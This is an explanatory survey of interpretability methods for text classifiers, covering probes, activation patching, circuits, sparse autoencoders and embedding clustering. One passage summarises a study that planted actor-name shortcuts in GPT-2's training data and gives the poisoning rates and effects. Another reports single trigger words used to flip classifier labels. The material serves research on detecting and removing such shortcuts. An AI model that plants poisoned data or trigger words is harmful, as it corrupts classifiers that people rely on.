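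Suppose the toy classifier is a prompted model that answers "negative" to "not good" with probability 0.82. "Not" has a 20% chance of being the word before "good", and the alternatives are words like "very" that leave the probability of "negative" at 0.12. The average probability of "negative" is then 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.26, and "not" scores log(0.82/0.26), or about 1.15. If "good" likewise has a 20% chance of following "not", it scores about 0.2. Both words make the answer "negative" more likely, which agrees with the leave-one-out result. Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to eight models, but they used only seven prompts and studied text generation rather than classification.

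## The case for explaining the connections inside the model

Networks A and B showed that two classifiers can give the same scores and still work differently inside. A third network, which we can call C, makes a clearer contrast with network A because it has no weights for single words:

- Network A: z = 2g − 0.5n − 3·max(0, g + n − 1)
- Network C: z = 2·max(0, g − n) − 0.5·max(0, n − g) − 1.5·max(0, g + n − 1)

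The units in network C respond to "good" without "not", to "not" without "good", and to both together. Both networks produce the same four logits as the toy classifier, so any method that uses only those texts and logits must give the same explanation for both. That explanation may correctly identify which words matter, but it cannot describe how each network computes the score from the words.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, that real models can differ in this way. Two models may give identical outputs while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. In the toy case, the difference matters in at least three situations.

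The simplest case is a new input. A real classifier works with embeddings, so a phrase like "hardly decent" might register as 0.6 of a "not" and 0.5 of a "good". Network A then gives a logit of 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 and labels the phrase positive, while Network C gives 0 − 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.2 and labels it negative.

The networks also respond differently to edits. If an engineer deletes the unit for both words, the logit of "not good" becomes 1.5 in network A and 0 in network C. Further training can also affect them differently. Suppose the developers train on the text "good" until its logit is 3, adjusting only the weights from the units to the output. In network A, the weight of "good" rises from 2 to 3, which also raises the logit of "not good" from −1.5 to −0.5. In network C, the logit of "not good" stays at −1.5 because the unit for "good" without "not" is inactive in that text.

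All of these are differences in behaviour, so more testing would reveal them, but only if the tester thought to try "hardly decent". A developer planning an edit would also like to know its effects in advance.

### Reading information off the embeddings

Most probes are logistic regressions that predict some property of a text from the embeddings at one layer. To find out whether a layer records negation, a researcher collects sentences with and without it, runs them through the classifier, stores the embeddings h and fits

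p(negation) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The classifier itself does not change. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about negation that a weighted sum can extract, and repeating the procedure at every layer shows where the information appears.

Linear probes would find no difference between the toy networks, because we can compute the unit values of one from those of the other by adding or subtracting. Let c be 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. For the four texts, the units of network A hold (g, n, c) and those of network C hold (g − c, n − c, c). In network C, for example, adding the unit for "not" alone to the unit for both words gives the presence of "not". Finding information with a probe doesn't establish whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only when researchers also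 change the embedding along the direction they found and observe the effect.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

If each neuron stood for one idea, we could read an explanation directly off the active neurons. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) tested this in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, to sort news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. For each of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, they collected the articles that strongly activated it, extracted their characteristic words and matched these to nouns in WordNet, a dictionary of concepts. Eleven neurons either never became active or yielded no nouns.

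GPT-4 then wrote sentences with and without the concepts assigned to each remaining neuron. A label passed if at least 80% of the sentences containing its concepts activated the neuron strongly. The labels of 31 of the 53 neurons passed a first round, and 25 of those passed a second. But seven of the 25 neurons had the same three concepts (Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip), and most of the others had labels like "software, code, internet" or "company, institution". These neurons seem to record little beyond the four topics the network was trained to output. Das and colleagues conclude that the concepts influence the output, but they did not switch any neurons off to check.

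In larger models, neurons often respond to several ideas that look unrelated to people. The most common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its embeddings have entries. (A feature here is a direction, or some other pattern, in the embeddings that corresponds to one idea.) Suppose a model has to record three topics in an embedding with only two entries. It can use three directions at equal angles:

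- sport: (1, 0)
- war: (−0.5, 0.87)
- money: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first entry is −0.5 for both war and money, so neither entry identifies a topic on its own. Multiplying the embedding by each topic's direction does identify the topic. An article about sport gives 1 for sport and −0.5 for each of the other two, and the model can ignore negative results. This arrangement depends on topics rarely occurring together, because an article about all three would have an embedding of (0, 0).

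Barez and colleagues emphasise that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can also have mixed meanings when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Either way, there is good reason to look for directions instead of relying on single neurons.

### Changing one part and watching the output

Ablation tests a component by removing or neutralising it, as the engineer did by deleting the unit for both words. Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces the component's value with the value it has on another text. The procedure, as described in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), has three steps:

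1. Run the classifier on a clean text, such as "not good", and store the value of every unit.
2. Run it on a corrupted text that lacks the feature of interest, such as "good".
3. Run the corrupted text again with one unit set to its stored value, and see how far the output moves towards the clean result.

The logit has to fall by 3.5, from 2 for "good" to −1.5 for "not good". Patching one unit at a time shows which units account for the fall:

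| Unit copied from "not good" into "good" | New logit | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, "not" | 1.5 | 14% |
| Network A, both words | −1 | 86% |
| Network C, "good" without "not" | 0 | 57% |
| Network C, both words | 0.5 | 43% |

Patching therefore distinguishes the networks, which probes could not do. Network A mostly reverses "good" by activating a correction, whereas over half of the effect in network C comes from a unit that stops activating. In a transformer, the two texts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions match, so a researcher would probably compare "not good" with "very good".

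Patching every connection separately can take thousands of runs. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a shortcut that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. It estimates each patch's effect by multiplying the change in a component's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. This estimate is exact for the output weights in networks A and C, but it can be misleading where the output levels off, for the same reason that gradient times input can.

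### The route a shortcut takes

Researchers use patching to find circuits, which are the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced one in a text classifier. They trained GPT-2 to label film reviews by answering a prompt with "A" or "B", and planted a shortcut in the training data. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones.

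Planting the names in about 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to mislead the model. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "bad" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" actor. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every positive review that named the "bad" actor and every negative review that named the "good" one.

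Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the route from the name to the label by comparing positive reviews that mentioned the bad actor with the same reviews with the name replaced by a random one of the same length and gender. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that also controls which later components receive the patched value. This method can separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components. They measured each effect on the difference between the "A" and "B" logits.

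The strongest direct effects came from a few attention heads in the later layers, mainly one in layer 11 and two in layer 10. Each self-attention layer has several heads, which copy information between positions in parallel. The main head attended more to the planted name than to random names. Patching the inputs to these heads traced the effect back to the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, and especially to the first block. The early blocks apparently retrieve something about the actor, and the late heads copy it to the position where the model answers.

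In GPT-2 each position has access only to earlier positions, so what the heads detect at the actor's name cannot reflect anything later in the review. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. Copying the circuit's activations from reviews with the bad actor into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the loss in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones, so the rest of the effect must pass through other parts of the model.

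The partial account was still useful. With the heads switched off, contradictory names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. A word attribution could have identified the name as the problem, but not the heads to switch off. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the experiments covered one kind of shortcut in one small model, and later heads sometimes compensate for those that researchers remove.

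The circuit also led to a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads that most affect the label and gives the token at position i the score

Σ_heads (attention to position i) × (label information the head reads at position i)

where label information means the effect on the difference between the two label logits. This takes one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME in the same experiments. It separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. However, the score belongs to a position and not strictly to a word. By the later layers, the vector at a full stop may have collected information from the entire sentence, and the method would then highlight the full stop.

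### Sparse autoencoders

Patching shows which component matters but not what its vector represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to break the vector down into features that people can recognise. It has an encoder that turns an embedding h with d entries into a longer list z with m entries, and a decoder that rebuilds the embedding from z:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt embedding ĥ as close as possible to h. Since only a few features may be active at once, the SAE rebuilds embeddings best if each feature stands for something that recurs across many texts. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

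In the example with three topics, an SAE could use the three directions as both encoder and decoder and set K to 1. For an article about sport, with the embedding (1, 0), the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5. TopK keeps only the 1, and the decoder returns (1, 0). The SAE therefore has a separate value for each of the three topics, which the embedding mixes in two entries.

Early SAEs added a penalty of λ Σ|z_i| to the training loss instead of using a fixed K. The penalty makes features sparse but also shrinks the values of those that remain active, which is one reason for using TopK or similar rules. No version is best for every purpose, and all of them leave the features unnamed. To name a feature, a person or a language model has to read the texts that activate it most and identify what they have in common.

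SAEs fail in several known ways. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may rarely or never activate. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" may fail to respond to "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. Retraining an SAE from a different random start often preserves fewer than half of its features, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to know what the model has learned. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating SAE features as one valid approximation rather than as the model's true features. If the user already knows which concept to look for, a probe may be more reliable.

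### Influential concepts and understandable concepts

A feature can describe a text well without affecting its label. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*. Their method, HI-Concept, predates the use of SAEs on text classifiers. It learns a small set of directions from which it can rebuild an embedding and reproduce the classifier's predictions. The training loss also includes a term that becomes smaller as the removal of a concept changes the output more:

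L_causal = −Σ |f(with the concept) − f(without the concept)|

On a BERT news classifier, removing one of HI-Concept's ten concepts changed the method's accuracy in recovering BERT's predictions by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The average change was 4.4 points for ConceptSHAP, an earlier method that looks for concepts sufficient to reproduce the predictions, and 3.0 points for HI-Concept without its causal term.

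Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to choose up to three words that caused each of 100 predictions. HI-Concept gave these words an average impact score of 0.83, and ConceptSHAP gave them 0.41. This is evidence that HI-Concept's explanations are plausible to people, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful to the model.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ClassifSAE, which adapts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the same task. ClassifSAE works on one embedding per text, taken at BERT's classification token or, for models that generate text, at the token just before the label. It differs from a standard TopK SAE in two ways.

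The SAE trains together with a small linear classifier, which sees only a subset of the features and has to predict the label that the language model gave. This pushes information relevant to the label into the subset, while the other features help to rebuild the remainder of the embedding. The other change is a cap on how often each feature may be active. With the cap at 10% and batches of 500 texts, a feature can be active in 50 texts without penalty. If it is active in more, its values outside the strongest 50 add to the loss. Without this cap, some features were active in a large part of the collection and rose and fell together. The full loss is

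L = 0.01·L_SAE + 1·L_class + 0.01·L_cap

After training, Le Bail and colleagues kept only the subset as concepts and tested three properties:

- **Completeness** is the share of texts that keep their label when the embedding rebuilt from the concepts replaces the original.
- **Causal effect** is how often the label changes when one concept is set to zero, counting only texts in which the concept was active. A concept that is active in 2% of texts and decides the label in all of them scores 100%, whereas an average over all texts would give it 2%.
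- **Interpretability** is the average similarity between texts that activate the same concept, according to a separate sentence-embedding model.

They compared five methods on seven language models, from BERT with 110 million weights to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The four datasets covered news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and sentiment in tweets. Each method looked for 20 concepts. Besides HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP, the competitors were a standard SAE and independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical technique for separating mixed signals. Averaged over all the models and datasets, the results were:

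| Method | Labels kept | Labels changed by removing an active concept | Similarity of texts (standardised) | Texts activating each concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| Standard SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

HI-Concept's concepts had the largest causal effect, and ClassifSAE's were the most coherent. Part of HI-Concept's advantage comes from training on an objective similar to the causal-effect measure. Causal effect and coherence may also conflict. Removing a concept that meant only "negative review" would change many labels, but the concept would explain almost nothing beyond the label itself. Narrower concepts are more informative, but a text usually has several of them, so removing one often leaves the label unchanged.

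Individual results differ from the averages. For Llama, removing a ClassifSAE concept changed 17.6% of labels, compared with 7.3% for HI-Concept. On film reviews, ClassifSAE had no lead in coherence for some models. With BERT, for example, texts that shared a concept had a similarity of 0.305, compared with 0.310 for the standard SAE. All the results come from a single random seed, which is a concern because SAE features vary a lot between seeds.

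The similarity measure is itself biased towards concepts that correspond to topics. A feature for "not" would be active in sentences about films, phones and football, so it would score poorly even if it responded to negation perfectly. Yet negation is the most important concept for explaining how a classifier handles "not good".

In further tests on one model, the joint classifier accounted for most of the gain in causal effect and the cap for most of the gain in coherence. ClassifSAE also trains faster than HI-Concept, taking 14 minutes instead of 84 for Llama on news articles, because it does not need to run the language model during training.

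One error shows what such concepts can add. A model labelled a report of Lithuania beating the US basketball team as world news instead of sports. Two of the three active ClassifSAE concepts pointed to sports. The third pointed to world news, and attributing its activation to the input words traced it to "(AFP) AFP", a news agency's tag. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this concept caused the mistake. That is plausible, but setting the concept to zero and checking whether the label changed to sports would test it directly.

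### Exploring thousands of features

ClassifSAE keeps the list of concepts short by design. A developer who does not know what to look for may prefer a larger, searchable set. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built SAEfarer for this purpose and present it in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE on a BERT news classifier, expanding each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only 8 could be active at a time.

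SAEfarer ranks the features by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors. For each feature, it builds a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted labels, from all the articles in which at least one token activates the feature. A developer who wants to know why the classifier labels technology articles as business can select the cell for that error. SAEfarer then ranks the features by the share of their articles that have this error. If a feature is active in 200 articles and 30 of them are technology articles that the classifier labelled as business, its score is 15%.

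Some features were very specific. One responded to the first number in a sports score, another to discussions of hostages, and another to the Nintendo Wii and DS. Features were less specific when they activated weakly. A feature that responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle also responded weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

Five PhD students in interpretability or explainability research, all familiar with SAEs, each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier with the tool. They gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100 and found the rankings helpful, but they had several criticisms:

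- The tool displayed only a few words around each activating token. Without the whole article, the students sometimes could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the dataset had the wrong label.
- Copying those few words into the tool's test box did not always reproduce the activation, because it could depend on words outside the excerpt.
- The tool treated each feature separately, but most of the students wanted to see all the features active in a given text. Some also wanted to find groups that tended to be active together.
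- Some features had no clear meaning, and one student thought that the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool's usefulness.

The request for groups has a technical basis, because no single unit in network A explains the score of "not good", which depends on the +2, the −0.5 and the −3 together. Kerrigan and colleagues also acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation. A feature may be common in misclassified articles because it causes the errors, or because it marks a subject that is hard to classify for other reasons. Patching or ablating the top-ranked features would be a natural next step. The pilot could not show whether the tool helps people who maintain classifiers for a living, since none took part.

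### Who can look inside, and what they still have to interpret

Most people affected by a classifier cannot inspect it, which is the main practical objection to this approach. All of these methods need access to the model's activations, and patching also requires the ability to change them. The objection is weaker for developers, because many classifiers are small models that organisations train themselves, and their owners can examine every weight. Explaining the connections is therefore mainly an option for those who can also repair the model, although an owner could give an auditor the same access.

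Another objection is that mechanistic methods take extra computation and research time. Barez and colleagues raise this point and recommend the methods as a complement to simpler tests. The explanations also tend to be incomplete. In one experiment, researchers replaced all the feed-forward blocks in an 18-layer language model with sparse features, and the model then chose the same next token for only about half of the prompts. ClassifSAE scored 96.9%, but on an easier test that only requires the right choice among two to four labels. An explanation can pass that test while missing much of the computation.

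Finally, features do not come with names. Das and colleagues took theirs from a dictionary, Le Bail and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest keywords from the 20 texts that activated each concept most, and SAEfarer lets its users choose the names. A name based on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones, as with the Space Shuttle. Even when the names are accurate, one also needs the connections to explain the score. The unit for both words should have the same name in networks A and C, but its weight is −3 in A and −1.5 in C, because in A it also has to cancel the +2 from "good".

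## The case for examining clusters of embeddings

Word attributions and circuits explain how a text gets its label, but they don't show how the model organises its task as a whole. The explanation for "not good" could look the same whether the model groups the phrase with other negative opinions or with other uses of "good".

Researchers sort embeddings into clusters and look for what the members of each cluster have in common. They call a cluster a latent concept when they take its members to be something the model has learned to group together. The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, describes probes as "largely confirmatory", since a probe for negation can only find negation. Berger sorted BERT's embeddings of the words in a book about Scottish cathedrals and abbeys into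 50 clusters and let three graduate students explore them. One of them found a group of words about religion and another about the structure of buildings, which few people would have thought to test for.

Like clustering, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need a list of concepts. But an SAE describes each embedding with several features, whereas most clustering methods assign it to one group. This makes clusters easier to read but also cruder, because a review that is both sarcastic and about the acting can only go in one cluster.

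### Building the clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, set out a procedure that later studies have mostly followed:

1. Run a collection of texts through the model and store the embedding of every word at one layer. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, average their embeddings.
2. Start with each embedding as its own cluster. Then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose union adds least to the total spread within clusters, which is Ward's criterion.
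3. Stop when K clusters remain.
4. Compare the members of each cluster with known categories, such as parts of speech, and record a match if the share in one category reaches a threshold.

For clusters A and B, the increase in spread is

cost(A, B) = |A|·|B| / (|A| + |B|) · ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖²

where |A| is the number of members. For two single words, this is half the squared distance between them. At the same distance, merging two clusters of ten words each costs ten times as much, so Ward's criterion tends to absorb small clusters before it joins large ones.

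Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's embeddings have only two entries:

| Word | Early layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "good" in the text "good" | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| "good" in the text "not good" | (4, 0) | (1, −4) |
| "terrible" in the text "terrible" | (0, 0) | (0, −4) |

In the early layer, the penalty for merging the two occurrences of "good" is 0.5, while the penalty for merging the "good" of "not good" with "terrible" is 8. With K = 2, the procedure therefore groups the words by spelling. In the last layer, the penalties for the same two merges are 32 and 0.5, so the procedure groups the "good" of "not good" with "terrible". Comparing the layers shows where the embeddings shift from clustering by word to clustering by opinion.

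Dalvi and colleagues applied the procedure to a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned, using about 210,000 words from news articles and K = 1,000. Ward's criterion requires the distances between all pairs of embeddings, which take about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 embeddings. To limit memory use, they dropped function words and every word that occurred more than ten times. This filter would have removed words as common as "not" and "good".

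Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Some were finer than any standard category. In BERT, for instance, decimal numbers that stood for percentages formed one cluster and those that stood for sums of money formed another. At a threshold of 90%, part-of-speech tags matched only 30% of the 1,000 clusters, and no other standard list of linguistic categories matched more than 23%. This supports examining clusters without a predefined list of categories. The 87% is generous, though, because people are good at finding relations among words and the annotators could accept any relation, including a shared ending or a capital letter.

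### When a cluster counts as positive

One can study a classifier by matching its clusters with the task's labels. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*. Each member of a cluster is one occurrence of a word and takes the label of the text it came from. A cluster is positive if at least 95% of its members come from positive texts, negative if at least 95% come from negative texts, and neutral otherwise. They considered only clusters with more than five different words.

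A cluster of 40 members is positive if at least 38 of them (95%) come from positive texts. With 36 (90%), it is neutral, although it would have passed at the 90% threshold of Dalvi and colleagues. A cluster of 40 occurrences of words like "good" and "great" can therefore include two from phrases like "not good" and still be positive, but a third would make it neutral.

"Neutral" therefore includes clusters that are 90% positive as well as evenly mixed ones. Durrani and colleagues report that their patterns held at higher and lower thresholds. The counts also depend on K and on how many clusters would pass the threshold by chance.

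### Clusters before and after fine-tuning

Durrani and colleagues compared three models before and after fine-tuning: BERT, its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, and ALBERT, a compact version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. They fine-tuned each model separately for sentiment, hate speech and natural language inference, and sorted the embeddings at each layer into 600 clusters.

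The lower layers kept many of their general language clusters. In BERT's lowest layer, 52% of the clusters had a counterpart in the version fine-tuned for sentiment, and the share fell layer by layer to almost zero at the top. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers still resembled the original, probably because a model whose layers share one set of weights cannot change its upper layers without also changing the lower ones.

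In experiments by Durrani and colleagues, fine-tuning reorganised BERT's upper layers around the labels it was trained to produce. Before fine-tuning, up to 23% of the clusters in a layer matched a part of speech. After training on sentiment, the figure was below 5% in the last layers. When BERT was instead trained to tag parts of speech, it rose above 80%.

Clusters that matched the task's labels appeared only after fine-tuning. In the original models every cluster was neutral in sentiment, whereas the upper layers of the fine-tuned models contained many positive and negative clusters. The hate speech models showed the same pattern, but the inference models did not, even though they had also learned their task. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the method fails here because the label depends on how two sentences relate, while each cluster contains single words. If so, the absence of label-aligned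 clusters is weak evidence that a model has not organised its embeddings around its task.

The number of clusters for a label is also a poor guide to how often the model assigns it. Negative clusters dominated the last two layers of BERT, while positive ones were more common in ALBERT. Yet both models predicted negative sentiment for most of 37,000 random sentences (69.5% for BERT and 64.4% for ALBERT).

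Durrani and colleagues then used the clusters to attack the models. They put a single word from a positive cluster in front of sentences the model had labelled negative, and did the reverse with negative clusters. With words from the five strongest clusters of each kind, the label changed in 41% to 45% of cases for BERT and 69% to 77% for ALBERT. They conclude that the models rely heavily on individual trigger words. The sentiment results support this, since adding one word should rarely change whether a review is positive or negative. Their highest figure, 91.5%, comes from adding words from toxic clusters to harmless sentences. It is harder to interpret, because a slur in front of a harmless sentence may really make it hateful. In the other direction, no added word made ALBERT relabel a toxic sentence as harmless.

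### Merging only texts with the same label

Dalvi and Durrani form their clusters without the labels, which they use only in the matching step. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) use the labels from the start in *DIRECTPROBE*, because they want to know how easily a classifier could separate the labels. DirectProbe begins with every labelled example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters with the same label. It rejects a merge if the new cluster would overlap with one that has a different label. Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

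Negation makes a good example. Suppose an embedding has two entries, the first being 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and the second being 1 if "not" comes before the adjective and 0 otherwise:

- "good" is at (1, 0) and is positive
- "not bad" is at (0, 1) and is positive
- "bad" is at (0, 0) and is negative
- "not good" is at (1, 1) and is negative

DirectProbe can merge "good" with "not bad", because the line between them touches neither negative point. After that merge, it cannot merge "bad" with "not good", because the line between them would cross the first line. It ends with three clusters for two labels, which means no straight line separates the positive texts from the negative ones. If fine-tuning moved "not bad" next to "good" and "not good" next to "bad", there would be two clusters, and a linear classifier could separate them.

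Zhou and Srikumar tested this reading of the cluster count on part-of-speech tagging, which has 17 labels. The embeddings of four models formed 17 clusters, and a linear classifier fitted their training data perfectly. The embeddings of RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, formed 1,487 clusters. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training data, so the cluster count can apparently be very large when only a few points are out of place.

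The distances between clusters provide information that the number of clusters does not. Zhou and Srikumar define the distance between two clusters as the width of the widest empty band that separates them. Classifiers tended to confuse labels whose clusters were close together. In a task on the relations between pairs of nouns, label pairs with distances in the lowest third of the range made up 44% of all pairs but accounted for 93% of the errors.

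### How fine-tuning moves the labels apart

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, used DirectProbe to follow five sizes of BERT through training. The results for the smallest, which has two layers, show how much simpler the arrangement becomes:

| Task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
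| Part of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 46 | 653 | 46 | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Function of a preposition | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Type of sentence (text classification) | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |

The accuracy figures come from a small neural network that Zhou and Srikumar trained on the embeddings. A big drop in the number of clusters did not always bring a big gain in accuracy. For part-of-speech tagging, the number of clusters fell by over 3,900 but accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, probably because the small network could already handle a complicated arrangement.

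In the base-sized BERT, the labels of the four word-level tasks were already separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed them further apart. Zhou and Srikumar think that wider gaps allow more classifiers to fit the data, and that this helps with new examples.

They tested this by fine-tuning the model on different tasks and measuring how the gaps changed for one task, identifying the function of prepositions. Without fine-tuning, a classifier identified the function correctly in 87.8% of cases. Training on the task itself widened the gaps around all 40 labels and raised accuracy to 89.6%. Training on a related task widened 27 of them and raised accuracy to 88.5%. Training on parts of speech narrowed all 40 and lowered accuracy to 83.2%. This makes sense, since a part-of-speech tagger has to treat all prepositions alike. The experiment is better evidence than a before-and-after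 comparison, because it tested a prediction that fine-tuning would do harm in a particular case.

Fine-tuning also made the training and test data diverge. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between all pairs of labels in each set, then calculated the correlation between the training and test distances. For one small BERT model on the preposition task, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44. This was the only case in which fine-tuning reduced accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.1%. One case is weak evidence about the cause, but it is a practical reason to examine clusters of new texts as well as clusters of training texts.

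DirectProbe cannot discover concepts nobody has labelled. It may show that positive and negative reviews are far apart, but not that the positive ones split into praise for the acting and praise for the plot.

### From clusters back to a single prediction

Clusters are global explanations, and a user who wants to know about one text needs a way to get from the text to a cluster. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, built one called LACOAT by combining clustering with attribution. It has four modules:

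- **ConceptDiscoverer** clusters the embeddings of the training texts with the procedure of Dalvi and colleagues. It includes the classification token of each text, so a cluster can consist of whole reviews.
- **PredictionAttributor** applies integrated gradients to the new text and selects the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total attribution.
- **ConceptMapper**, a logistic regression, assigns the embedding of each selected token to one of the clusters.
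- **PlausiFyer** asks ChatGPT to describe what the cluster and the new text have in common.

An attribution for "not good" might give "good" a high score without showing how the model represented the word. LACOAT would show whether the embedding of "good" was in a cluster with words of praise or with complaints. In the last layer, the most important token in a sentiment task is usually the classification token, so the user sees a sample of training reviews from that token's cluster.

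The mapping is approximate. For film reviews embedded with BERT's last layer, the logistic regression assigned 68% of held-out embeddings to the right cluster and ranked the right cluster in its top five for 94%. A user would therefore see a neighbouring cluster about a third of the time.

Four annotators assessed LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. By majority vote, the cluster was relevant in 48 cases and helped them understand the prediction in 44. The text from ChatGPT helped in 17 cases, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in 4. It helped with only one of the 22 wrong predictions, where people need explanations most. For these, ChatGPT often responded that it could find no relation between the input text and the cluster. Yu and colleagues had deliberately withheld the predicted label from ChatGPT. When they included it, ChatGPT described a connection with the label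 whether or not the label was correct, a clear example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

The annotators' answers show that the clusters are plausible too. To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues took the most relevant cluster for each text and subtracted the average embedding of its members from the embedding at the classification token. They then let the rest of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model predict the label again:

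| Task | Labels changed by subtracting the cluster | Labels changed by subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Natural language inference | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The clusters clearly contain something that affects the output, but comparing them with random vectors exaggerates how specific it is. If a review lies close to the centre of its cluster, subtracting the centre removes most of the embedding and leaves the classifier with little information. With two labels, one would then expect about half the predictions to change, which is near the observed figures. Subtracting a random vector of the same length leaves the embedding largely intact because the vector points in an unrelated direction. Subtracting the centre of a different positive cluster would be a fairer test of whether "praise for the acting" matters.

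The most interesting result comes from comparing XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa, which were fine-tuned on the same data and labelled the same input correctly. LACOAT assigned the input to a large, varied cluster in XLM-RoBERTa with many words about finance and economics, and to a small cluster in RoBERTa that consisted mostly of units of measurement. As with the toy networks A and C, the label alone does not reveal the difference. Unlike patching, however, the clusters do not show that the difference affects how either model computes the label.

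### Larger collections and newer models

Clustering with Ward's criterion needs too much memory for large collections. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) replaced it with k-means, which doesn't compare every pair of embeddings. K-means starts with K centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the centres settle.

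On a BERT model fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging, k-means clustered 906,000 words with 14 GB of memory, while Ward's criterion needed 450 GB for 245,000. In the last layer, 68% of the k-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 48% of Ward's. K-means reached 60% on the smaller collection, so part of the gain comes from the method and part from the extra data. The comparison assumes that clusters are better when they match the labels, which is reasonable for a model trained on those labels but would not suit a search for unexpected concepts.

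The savings also made it possible to cluster phrases of two to five words from a sentiment model. Phrases suit this task better than single words because "not good" can then be clustered as a unit. Hawasly and colleagues show examples of positive and negative phrase clusters but leave a detailed study for later. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to computer code in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applying k-means to code models and having people label 500 of the clusters.

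Recent studies replace clustering with a learned codebook, a list of K vectors. A small network assigns each embedding to the nearest vector in the list, and another is trained to rebuild the embedding from that vector. The result resembles a sparse autoencoder in which exactly one feature is active. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to predict the embeddings of a higher layer from those of a lower one.

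Some groups depended on context in the way this approach needs. In a film-review model, the word "entertainment" fell into a group that was 91% negative when it appeared in a negative review, and into one that was 97% positive when it appeared in a positive review. Most groups were much more mixed. In tasks with two labels, the more common label accounted for 60% to 76% of a group's members on average, compared with 50% under random assignment, so few typical groups would pass the 95% rule.

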